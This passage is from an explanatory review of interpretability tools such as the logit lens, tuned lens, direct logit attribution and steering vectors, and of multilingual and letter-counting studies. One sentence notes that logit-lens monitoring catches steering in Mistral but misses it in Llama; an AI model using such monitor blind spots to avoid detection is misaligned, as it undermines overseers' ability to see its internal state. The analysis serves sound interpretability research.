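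Some gaps were large. In the instruction-tuned Llama, steering produced a word's first letter 96% of the time, while the lens found it only 4.7% of the time. For capitals in the base Llama, the figures were 88% and 5.6%, although a separate table gives an average steering accuracy of 66.5% over the eight phrasings.

The vectors' token lists were mostly junk, such as *deo* and *aber*, even for tasks where steering worked more than 90% of the time. On average, at most two of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. The first-letter vector was a partial exception, since most of its top tokens in the base Llama were single characters. Nadaf's lists were less readable than those of Todd and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, layers and methods of computing the vectors, so the cause isn't clear.

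Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions rather than answers. The junk lists are consistent with this, and so is the finding that steering worked best in early layers, long before most answers were readable with the logit lens. The further claim that some answers are unreadable at every layer is less well supported. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. The 5.6% for capitals comes from layer 32, Llama's last, so the unsteered model almost never had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens. That rate is surprisingly low for prompts such as "The capital of France is".

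With the capitals vector added, the lens's score still never rose above 7.8%, even though the model now usually gave the right capital. If the search over layers included the last one, either the capital usually came after the first word the model wrote, or the scoring checked for the wrong version of the token, such as one without a leading space. In both cases, the low score would reflect the test rather than what the middle layers contain.

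Nadaf also tried a restricted tuned lens:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1+\delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

This map multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own factor and adds a constant. In Llama it has about 8,000 adjustable numbers per layer, compared with nearly 17 million for the full matrix of an ordinary tuned lens. Of 14 cases in which steering worked and the logit lens failed, 13 remained when this map was used (the paper lists ten such cases elsewhere). Nadaf concludes that the middle layers don't store answers in rotated coordinates, but the check excludes only differences in scale and offset, because this map can't undo a rotation. If the toy model stores (1, 0) after a quarter turn, as (0, 1), rescaling each entry can't recover it because the first entry stays zero, and adding the constant doesn't help either.

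A small neural network trained to find the answer in the hidden state recovered it in five of the ten main cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the right letter was in the network's top ten 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the lens. To control for lucky guessing, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers, and it scored 35% on the same task. On a task about the colours of objects, the real network scored 82–88%, but the shuffled one did at least as well because there are so few colours to choose from, so the high score isn't evidence that the real network found the answer in the hidden state.

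Nadaf infers that the five recovered answers were stored in a non-linear form, but the comparison did not include an unrestricted linear map, which might also have recovered them.

The lens did detect steering in the instruction-tuned Mistral, where adding the colour vector raised the lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8%. Someone monitoring a model with the logit lens might therefore notice this kind of steering in Mistral but miss it in Llama. A list of meaningless tokens is no evidence that a vector does nothing. The only way to find out is to add the vector and see what the model writes.

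### Splitting a logit among components

Token lists can also mislead about which part of a model deserves credit for an output. Because the final hidden state is a running total of the components' outputs, each token's logit is a sum as well. If we fold the fixed parts of the normalisation into the unembedding and leave out its bias term,

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c \frac{w_t \cdot o_c}{s}$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, $w_t$ is the token's unembedding row and $s$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the state. Reading each term as that component's contribution is called direct logit attribution. In the toy model, which has no normalisation, *dog* finishes 2 ahead of *cat*. The middle state (2, 1) contributes −1 to this lead and the later layers' (−1, 2) contributes 3.

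The terms always sum to the right total, but a term needn't equal the effect of removing its component. Suppose an early attention head adds (3, 0) to the toy state, and a later head reads this and adds (−3, 0). Direct logit attribution gives the early head 3 points for *cat* and the later head −3. If we remove the early head, the later head has nothing to cancel and adds nothing, so the prediction stays the same.

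Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. To track what happened to each head's output, they measured how much of it remained in the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the residual stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention heads, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the first head's output, and together they typically removed 91% of it.

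The removal depended on what the first head had written. When the researchers kept the first head's output out of the value inputs of those later heads, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12.

Direct logit attribution then gave both the writer and the erasers large scores of opposite sign. Over 30 samples of training text, their contributions to the gap between the model's top two tokens had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasers cancelled about 61% of the writer's apparent contribution.

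Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which the first head seemed to help work out the answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which GELU-4L completes with *bottom*, and the head's score favoured *bottom* over *top*. On all four prompts, the head's score hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text. The same replacement changed the scores of four other heads a great deal.

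They conclude that the head made no direct contribution to these predictions, but the experiment shows only that its score doesn't depend on the prompt. The head could still affect the output by raising the score of *bottom* by the same amount every time, much as GPT-2's final bias term favours common words whatever the text. Removing the head and running the rest of the model would measure its full effect, including any change in what the later heads erase. The result also comes from a single head in a very small model.

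A high direct logit attribution score is therefore good evidence of what a component wrote, but showing that the component mattered requires an intervention. Janiak and colleagues also recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for one word cancels out.

Large contributions of opposite sign seem to be normal in bigger models too. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split logits among individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net total. In a 12-layer model with GPT-2's architecture, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net score, but thousands are needed when contributions are counted by absolute size. The first number is small partly because the largest positive terms are measured against a total that the negative terms have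 already reduced.

An ablation gives stronger support for the idea that few components matter. Oskin kept eight chosen components at the last position, set all the others there to zero and let the eight recompute their outputs. The model still produced the same token. In 115 predictions, it never did so when the eight components were chosen at random.

In the same model, a vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the unembedding, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. A token list for an early component therefore mostly describes something that won't reach the output in that form, though it may still reach other components on the way. Oskin compared what one mid-model component wrote with what another read. The correlation was −0.02 when the write was scored through the unembedding and the read in its own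 layer's terms, and it rose to 0.28 when both were scored in the reading layer's terms.

### Neurons that change confidence

Direct logit attribution also holds the divisor $s$ fixed, but some neurons work by changing it. We can see how by adding a third entry, which the unembedding ignores, to the toy model's final state (1, 3) and dividing the state by its root mean square, as RMSNorm does.

| Final state | Divisor | Logits for *cat*, *dog*, *fish* | Probabilities |
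|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0) | 1.83 | 0.55, 1.64, −0.55 | 0.23, 0.69, 0.08 |
| (1, 3, 6) | 3.92 | 0.26, 0.77, −0.26 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.18 |

A neuron that adds (0, 0, 6) scores zero for all three words, yet it lowers the probability of *dog* from 0.69 to 0.51. It makes the state longer, so every logit shrinks after normalisation. The order of the words stays the same, but the model becomes less confident.

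In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied real neurons of this kind, which they call entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They looked for last-layer neurons with long value vectors but very similar scores for all tokens, and selected six in GPT-2 small. The length of these vectors is puzzling at first, because weight decay penalises long vectors, so training should have shortened them if they did nothing.

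The six neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's hidden states. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding showed that the singular values for those dimensions are close to zero, so writing into them barely changes the unembedding's output.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first with the divisor free to respond and then with it held fixed. Fixing the divisor did not significantly change the effect of 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect of the entropy neurons. Changes in the divisor explained about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where these neurons must also work in some other way.

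*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) independently supports this. In ordinary GPT-2 medium, removing the three strongest confidence neurons reduced the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, removing them changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

These neurons can limit the model's confidence when text repeats. GPT-2 small becomes very confident that a repeated passage will continue as before. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first reading. The entropy during the second reading fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Lower confidence raises the loss slightly when the model is right, but reduces it a lot when the model would otherwise be confidently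 wrong.

Direct logit attribution attributes almost no effect to such a neuron. A logit lens on the complete hidden state does include the neuron's effect, because the lens recomputes the divisor, but anyone who prints only the top ten tokens, without their probabilities, will miss it.

Entropy neurons may do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that removing them had a larger effect than removing random sets of neurons on whether models relied on the prompt or on what they had learned in training. Rescaling all the logits can't change which token ranks first, so unless the models were sampling tokens, some of these neurons must also affect the ranking.

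Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Their token lists are clear but easy to misread. One neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This brings the predictions closer to the general word frequencies and makes the model less confident, rather than making the predictions more specific, because Pythia otherwise predicts common words even more often than they occur. The list correctly describes what the neuron adds, but the neuron's effect depends on the existing prediction. Liu and colleagues argue that the single frequency direction they found in the unembedding accounts for these neurons. The direction is much easier to find than the neurons, since finding it requires only word counts and the unembedding matrix.

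### Directions the unembedding barely reads

The directions with the smallest singular values have another use in Llama 2. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) calls the bottom 5% of them (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model) "dark", by analogy with dark matter, because they hardly affect the logits directly.

Cancedda expected the model to use this space to store long-range information about a text without interfering with next-word prediction. To test this, he removed different ranges of directions from the hidden states and measured the loss on 405 short texts. Removing the dark directions after layer 3 raised the loss significantly, which suggests that they hold more than noise. When he removed a somewhat larger dark range at the same point, the model answered a prompt about watching grizzly bears with strings such as "the E, the S, the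 15, the 16".

The cause was an attention sink. An attention head must spread a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. Llama 2 sends the surplus to a special token at the start of every text. At layer 3, a feed-forward layer gives that token a very long vector, which lies almost entirely in the dark directions. The vector attracts the surplus attention and stays in place until the last few layers, where the model erases it.

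Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Cancedda swapped the dark parts of the hidden states between texts. This changed every token except the first, which is the same in all texts. Although the other tokens lost their correct dark signals, the loss no longer jumped. In the second, filtering only the first token did make the loss jump.

When the dark directions were kept, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. The directions that the unembedding reads least can therefore matter more than many that it reads well. These results are from Llama 2, and other models may handle surplus attention differently.

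Dark directions can also have a small effect on the logits. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, constructed a hidden state whose logits approximate the logarithm of word frequency, then removed one singular direction at a time. In the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models they tested, the directions with the largest and smallest singular values had the greatest influence on the 100 most common tokens. A long vector in the dark directions might therefore still slightly raise or lower the logits of common words.

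However, this test does not measure how strongly real hidden states use those directions. Constructing the state divides by each singular value, and computing its logits multiplies by the same value, so the two cancel. A direction that the unembedding weights very weakly can then look as important as one it weights strongly, because the constructed state contains so much of it.

Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break hidden states into a large set of mostly inactive features, also find features in this space. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some of these features change the output's entropy much more than random features do, apparently through RMSNorm, while others barely affect it.

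A vector in the dark directions still has a token list, because even tiny scores can be sorted, but the tokens at the top are close to meaningless. Comparing the spread of the scores with the spread for an ordinary vector of the same length would reveal this, and is essentially how Stolfo and colleagues found the entropy neurons. A very narrow spread shows that the vector has little direct effect on which token the model predicts, but not whether it changes the model's confidence, directs its attention or does nothing.

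### Scoring lenses by intervention

A token list alone isn't enough to establish what a direction does, so Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, judged interpretability methods by whether people can use them to change a model's output. They compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering vectors on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

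A lens normally turns a hidden state into token scores, so the researchers had to make it work in reverse. They projected the hidden state into the vocabulary, raised the score of a chosen token above all the others, and converted the edited scores back with a pseudo-inverse:

$$z = xD, \qquad z'_i = \alpha\,\max(z), \qquad x' = z'D^{+}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $D$ is the unembedding (preceded by the fitted map for the tuned lens) and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The experiment used ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of the text, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

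For edits of the same size, the two lenses generally had the highest success rates, except for a set of directions trained for steering, which was available only for Gemma. When the researchers allowed only a small loss of coherence, the logit lens succeeded about half the time and the tuned lens about 60% of the time. This is further evidence against the view in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the two lenses have little use for interventions. But asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

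A method's accuracy at detection can be a poor guide to how well it controls the model. The probes identified every topic with 100% accuracy but needed much larger edits to have an effect, probably because they had learned incidental features of the training sentences. The sparse autoencoders' feature labels were unreliable. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans.

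The test suits the lenses unusually well because success means that the model writes a particular word, and the lenses' directions come from the matrix that produces words. The test shows that pushing a hidden state towards *coffee* tends to make the model write *coffee*, but not that a model with *coffee* in its middle-layer list was using the concept. Showing that would require a test on an intermediate step, like the J-lens swaps between *spider* and *ant*.

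Edits in very different directions can also have the same effect. The sparse autoencoders' edits were almost at right angles to the lenses' edits, even when both made the model write the same word. An edit that works is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

The lenses could not be used for one of the harder tasks, making the model write in French, because no token in the vocabulary stands for writing in French. Todd and colleagues' French vector had come close to doing this in GPT-J, where it sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence as well as the word.

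## Llama 2 and the claim that multilingual models think in English

When Llama 2 translates a French word into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word for it in the middle layers. There are at least three possible explanations for this, and only one involves the model working in English, although people often take the result to mean that multilingual models think in English.

### English first, Chinese last

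Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2 at three sizes. Its training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that was still 2.6 billion tokens. Their translation prompts gave four word pairs, such as *neige* and 雪 (snow), and then a fifth word to translate from French, German or Russian, such as *fleur* (flower). Their cloze prompts asked for the missing word in a sentence, such as one about an object used to play soccer and basketball. All 139 Chinese answers were single tokens with single-token English translations. The team also ran the prompts with German, French and Russian answers.

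At each layer, they recorded the logit lens's probability for the right word in the target language and for its English equivalent. When the 80-layer Llama 2 70B translated into Chinese, neither word had any noticeable probability in layers 1–40, where the lens's output was close to uniform over the vocabulary. The English word was more probable in layers 41–70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in layers 71–80. The word in the input language had no probability at any layer, so the lens wasn't just repeating the prompt. The smaller Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B behaved the same way.

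Among the main languages, the only exception was the task of repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rose alongside English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens for whole words, as all the Chinese test words did. Estonian is evidence against this idea, because it behaved much like Chinese on the repetition task in Llama 2 7B even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

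The team chose not to use the tuned lens, because it would have tended to skip any English intermediate and show the Chinese answer.

### Concepts rather than words

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, English is a semantic pivot rather than a lexical one, and they don't conclude that the model translates into English and then works in it.

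Part of their argument rests on a measure they call token energy, which compares a hidden state's direction with the rows of the unembedding:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_i\,\cos^2(h, w_i)}{\mathrm{mean}_{i,j}\,\cos^2(w_i, w_j)}$$

A state that pointed along a typical token's row would have an $E$ of about 1. In Llama 2 70B, $E$ stayed around 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to about 0.3 just as Chinese became more probable than English. Most of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that have little to do with the next word, which leaves plenty of room for other information, such as the context and the target language.

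This is evidence that the state contains more than an English word, but not that the English word is absent. The measure reaches only 0.3 even in the last layers, where the state clearly encodes a particular Chinese word. Like other cosines involving unembedding rows, it also depends on where the rows are centred.

### Three explanations for the same list

Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first encodes the concept of a flower, and the second is positive for Chinese and negative for English. The table shows three ways *flower* could outrank 花, the Chinese word for it, in a middle layer.

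| Explanation | Row for *flower* | Row for 花 | Middle state | Score for *flower* | Score for 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the English word as a step | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (3, −0.5) | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| The concept has no language but lies nearer to the English row | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| The concept has no language and the English row is longer | (1, −0.75) | (0.8, 0.6) | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.4 |

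The gap is 0.6 in all three models, so each would give *flower* a probability of 65% if these were the only two tokens. The state itself contains something English only in the first model. The later layers of all three could produce 花 by adding (0, 3).

The last two explanations are hard to tell apart using one pair of words, because English has the same advantage for the same state under both. They differ for other words. If the readout favours English tokens in general, because their rows are longer or they are more frequent, unrelated English words should also score too high.

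There is some evidence that the readout favours English. Wendler and colleagues plotted hidden states and words together, with words closer to the states that gave them higher probability. The English words formed a cluster that the states passed through on the way to the Chinese cluster. They infer that a state gives high probability to a whole language as well as to the right word. A readout that favours English would explain this, but so would a state that is itself partly English. They report the average length of the unembedding rows, but not separate averages for English and Chinese. Subtracting each token's average logit over a large sample of Chinese text would be a useful control.

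But a general preference for English can't explain why the lens shows *flower* rather than another English word. The state must contain the concept in some form, and the bias can at most determine the language in which the lens displays it.

### Content words and function words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models write 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit-lens lists. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

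Some of these matches may be accidental. Looking for the English equivalents of words from a different sentence would show how many. The test also can't distinguish English from Dutch, French or German when a word is spelled the same in both languages, such as the Dutch *water*.

The difference between types of word is more informative. Across the test sentences, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed English for *eau* (water), *lac* (lake) and *soleil* (sun), but not for *du* or *le*. If the readout were biased towards English, it should favour the most common English words at least as much as *lake*. So these results count against readout bias as the main explanation, at least in those two models.

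They also limit the claim that models think in English. Even if the model selects its nouns in English, it doesn't seem to compose an English sentence and then translate it.

### Moving the concept and the language separately

If the model represents concepts separately from languages, it should be possible to change one without the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, without using a lens. They took a prompt for translating *book* from German into Italian and copied the hidden state at its last token into a prompt for translating *lemon* from French into Chinese. The answer depended on the layer at which they copied it:

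| Layer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | *lemon* in Chinese |
| 12–16 | *lemon* in Italian |
| 17–31 | *book* in Italian |

Copying at layers 12–16 thus changed only the language. Copying the states from the word being translated, instead of from the end of the prompt, changed only the concept, and the model gave *book* in Chinese.

These results could still mean that the model has a separate representation of *book* for every language and translates between each pair. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for a concept over prompts with five different input languages. If each language had its own incompatible representation, the model shouldn't be able to use the average. But the model translated the averaged concept better than one taken from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement. Averaging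 across languages also helped other models, including Qwen 1.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Aya 23 8B.

In another experiment, they inserted averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself.

This is strong evidence that languages share a representation of simple concepts, but weaker evidence that the representation is neutral between languages. If Llama 2 converted every input word into English first, the states for German *Buch* and Spanish *libro* would both contain *book*, and averaging them would reduce noise just as well. None of the prompts in the averaging experiment used English, but the model could still have used it internally.

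The order of events counts against one version of the English account, in which the model first finds an English answer and then works out which language it needs. The output language was fixed by about layer 12, before the concept arrived at the last token and before the lens showed much English. However, Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order, so the sequence probably depends on the task.

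### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues use steering experiments to argue against a language-neutral concept space. For each of 72 target words, they computed a separate steering vector in each language by comparing hidden states on sentences about a topic with those on contrasting sentences. They then added the vectors while the model was writing. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They reason that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

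The vectors come from hidden states, not the unembedding, so long English rows in the unembedding can't have affected how they were made. The result is therefore useful evidence that English has some special status inside the model. But a simpler explanation than English-centred concepts is that the model understands English sentences better and so probably produces less noisy hidden states for them. An English vector may then contain the same language-neutral concept with less noise. The improvement that Dumas and colleagues got from averaging suggests that such noise matters. Comparing the English vector with an average over several other languages would help to distinguish the two explanations.

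Other results in the same paper fit a shared representation quite well. Vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar, though part of each depended on the language. Schut and colleagues also blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent. If both contain the same fact plus a language component, a blend should keep the fact:

$$\alpha\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

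On a set of such questions, blending changed the answer's language without much loss of accuracy, although the models tended to answer in English.

The two teams may disagree less than it appears. Schut and colleagues point out that a model can encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when generating text, and that translating one word is a very different task from writing an open-ended sentence.

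### Swapping *big* for *long* in Claude

The J-lens also shows English words on Chinese prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude answers a question in Chinese about the opposite of 小 (small) with 大 (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens lists contain *big*, *bigger* and the word *Chinese* alongside 大. When the researchers swapped the directions for *big* and *bigger* with those for *long* and *longer*, the answer changed to 长 (long). They suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English here and keeps a separate record of the language it should translate into.

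The swap shows that the model uses what the *big* direction picks out, but not that it uses anything English. For one pair of words with J-lens vectors $v$ and amounts $c$, the swap changes the hidden state by

$$h' - h = (c_{\text{big}} - c_{\text{long}})\,(v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}})$$

Suppose each vector is the sum of a concept and a language, so that $v_{\text{big}} = b + e$ and $v_{\text{long}} = l + e$, where $e$ stands for English. Then $e$ cancels in the difference between them, which is $l - b$. Swapping the Chinese vectors for 大 and 长 would push the state in exactly the same direction. Real vectors won't divide up so neatly, but we should expect the swap to succeed whether or not the model uses English words.

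Nanda has a similar reservation. Words for the same thing in different languages probably have similar vectors that differ mainly by a language component. English tokens may also have slightly longer unembedding rows because they are more common, which would make their scores vary more from text to text. A top-k list shows only the highest scores, so it would favour English tokens. On balance, Nanda still thinks the results suggest that Claude represents things in English by default, but doesn't consider this crucial to the paper's main claims.

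Some other evidence in the same paper points towards shared concepts. Gurnee and colleagues examined features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with a large set of mostly inactive features. The top J-lens tokens for one feature's input direction included *water*, *água* and *eau*, along with common French words such as *avec* and *dans*. Its output direction promoted *eau*, and similar features promoted the beginnings of the French words for *love* and *game*. This looks like the last step of the second explanation, in which a concept close to its names in many languages combines with information about the target language to give a particular word. But these are three chosen examples, so they don't show how much of Claude's translation works this way.

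It is also unclear whether the word *Chinese* in the list determines which language the model writes in. In the earlier experiment with Spanish passages, Claude kept writing in Spanish after the swap to *French*, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage. Something other than the language's name seems to control the output language, at least in ordinary writing.

### Models trained on other languages

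The middle layers don't always favour English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared English-dominated models with models further trained in a second language and models trained from scratch mostly on other languages. According to Schut and colleagues' summary, the middle layers favoured Japanese in both Swallow, which was further trained on Japanese, and LLM-jp, which was trained on Japanese and English from the start.

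So the pattern seems to follow the training data. This doesn't identify the cause, because all three explanations predict it. A model trained mostly on Japanese could use Japanese words as intermediate steps, have concepts that lie closer to Japanese tokens, or have an unembedding that favours Japanese.

Nanda suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English. The J-lens lists from Qwen that contained 什么意思 ("what meaning") fit this guess. But Qwen has a single token for that phrase, which may be the only reason it appeared in Chinese, and the underlying concept could still belong to no language.

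### Which claim survives

Good evidence supports the narrow claim that, in models trained mostly on English, the logit lens often shows the English word for a concept before the word the model is about to write, especially for nouns and verbs. The patching experiments also show that languages share representations of simple concepts, and the steering results make it likely that English has some advantage inside the model as well as in the readout.

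The lists don't establish that these models think in English, because concepts that merely lie closest to English words would produce the same lists. So far, the patching and swapping results fit both explanations. Schut and colleagues consider it likely that thinking in English makes models culturally biased, but the lists support this claim even less, since a list containing *flower* doesn't show whose attitudes to flowers the model has learned.

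A better test would use pairs of words that English translates with a single word. German *wissen* (to know a fact) and *kennen* (to know a person) usually correspond to French *savoir* and *connaître*, but both are *know* in English. If a model translating from German to French represented only the English word in its middle layers, it would often confuse the two. If it translates both correctly while the lens shows *know* for each, the state contains a distinction that the English word can't express.

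## Correct answers in middle layers: does the model believe them?

Language models are often bad at counting the letters in a word. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that models frequently work out the right count and then suppress it in their last layers. The evidence that the models hold information about the count is fairly good, but the evidence that they suppress it is weaker. The study also doesn't test most of what would make the count a belief, so it doesn't show that a model believes one answer and gives another.

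### A hidden letter count

The study tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the instruction-tuned models scored about 40%. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers regardless of the word.

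Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to find the count in the models' hidden states, with a separate probe for each letter and layer. At the last token of the word, the probes found the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information evidently gets lost between the two positions.

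No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes couldn't memorise each word's counts. But they could still use shared endings such as *-tion*, which guarantees at least one *i*. If a hidden state records separately that the second and third letters of *apple* are *p*, a linear probe can also add these up to get a count that the model never computed. Applying the probe for *p* to prompts about the number of *l*s could test this. If it counted *p* equally well there, the state would contain the word's spelling rather than an answer to the question.

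The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. On about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, the researchers tracked the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and that of the right one:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

The gap widened mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward layer added about 4 percentage points, the final layer's attention 9, and its feed-forward part 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening (7.5 points) came from the final feed-forward layer.

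However, the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the right answer can widen even when the right answer doesn't become less likely. Suppose that before the last layer the lens assigns probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 to the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and that the last layer raises all three tenfold while lowering the probabilities of other words. If the right answer is 2 and the model outputs 1, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.10, although the right answer has become ten times as likely and its odds against 1 haven't changed. The final gap also has to be positive, because the sample contains only wrong answers. A better measure would be whether the right number becomes less likely relative to the third number, which is neither the right answer nor the model's.

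The causal tests give the suppression claim a little support. Datta and colleagues changed the word or the letter in a prompt, copied hidden states from the original prompt into the changed one, and measured how far this restored the preference for the original answer. No attention head clearly specialised in carrying the count, and one late head in Qwen2.5-3B lowered the score by 10–15%. But they tested only prompts where the model already favoured the right answer, so the results give little evidence about the errors. They left attempts to fix the errors for later work, so we don't know whether switching off the supposed suppressors would improve the counting.

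### Misleading examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) did include that kind of test in an earlier study, *Overthinking the Truth*. They asked models to classify texts after seeing up to 40 worked examples. In the misleading prompts, every example had a wrong label, and the errors were consistent, so that every positive text might be labelled *negative*. They applied the logit lens to each layer of 11 models on 14 datasets.

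Accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples in the early layers, then split sharply. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With wrong examples, GPT-J's final accuracy was 37.4%, but stopping after layer 16 of 28 raised it to 47.7%. DoLa relies on the opposite pattern, in which correct answers gain probability in the late layers. The gain from stopping early was much smaller in some other models, at 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error. Belrose and colleagues later found the same pattern with the tuned lens in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the plain lens works badly.

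Removing only GPT-J's late attention heads helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late feed-forward parts did almost nothing. Halawi and colleagues then used a toy task to find five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Switching off these five heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, and did little harm to accuracy when the examples were right. Switching off five random heads made hardly any difference.

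So late components do override a correct answer that the lens can decode from earlier layers. It is less clear that the model "knows" the right answer and says the wrong one, as Halawi and colleagues put it. GPT-J's middle layers may not yet reflect the examples. Also, 40 consistent examples arguably redefine the task, which would make *negative* the right label for a positive text.

They also prefer the lens to probes because a hidden state has so many dimensions that a probe can often find an answer in it. High accuracy under the logit lens is stronger evidence, since it means that the answer lies along a direction the model itself decodes from. The counting study used probes to find the right counts, so by this standard it has only the weaker kind of evidence for its hidden answer.

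### Is the count a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, one that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. A letter count doesn't quite qualify, because it describes a word, not the truth of a statement. A closer test would give the model statements such as "*Apple* contains two *p*s" and "*Apple* contains one *p*" and look for a consistent difference between its internal representations of true and false ones. We can still assess the count itself on their four criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

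It does best on accuracy, since the probes are right more than 80% of the time. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that in any practical dataset, truth can coincide with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online. Word length is an obvious candidate here, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

Coherence is mostly untested. The count should stay the same when the question is rephrased, but the probes were trained on all the phrasings together. A simple check would be to train the probes on all but one phrasing and test them on the one left out. The counts should also be consistent with each other. For example, the number of *p*s in *apple pie* should equal the number in *apple* plus the number in *pie*.

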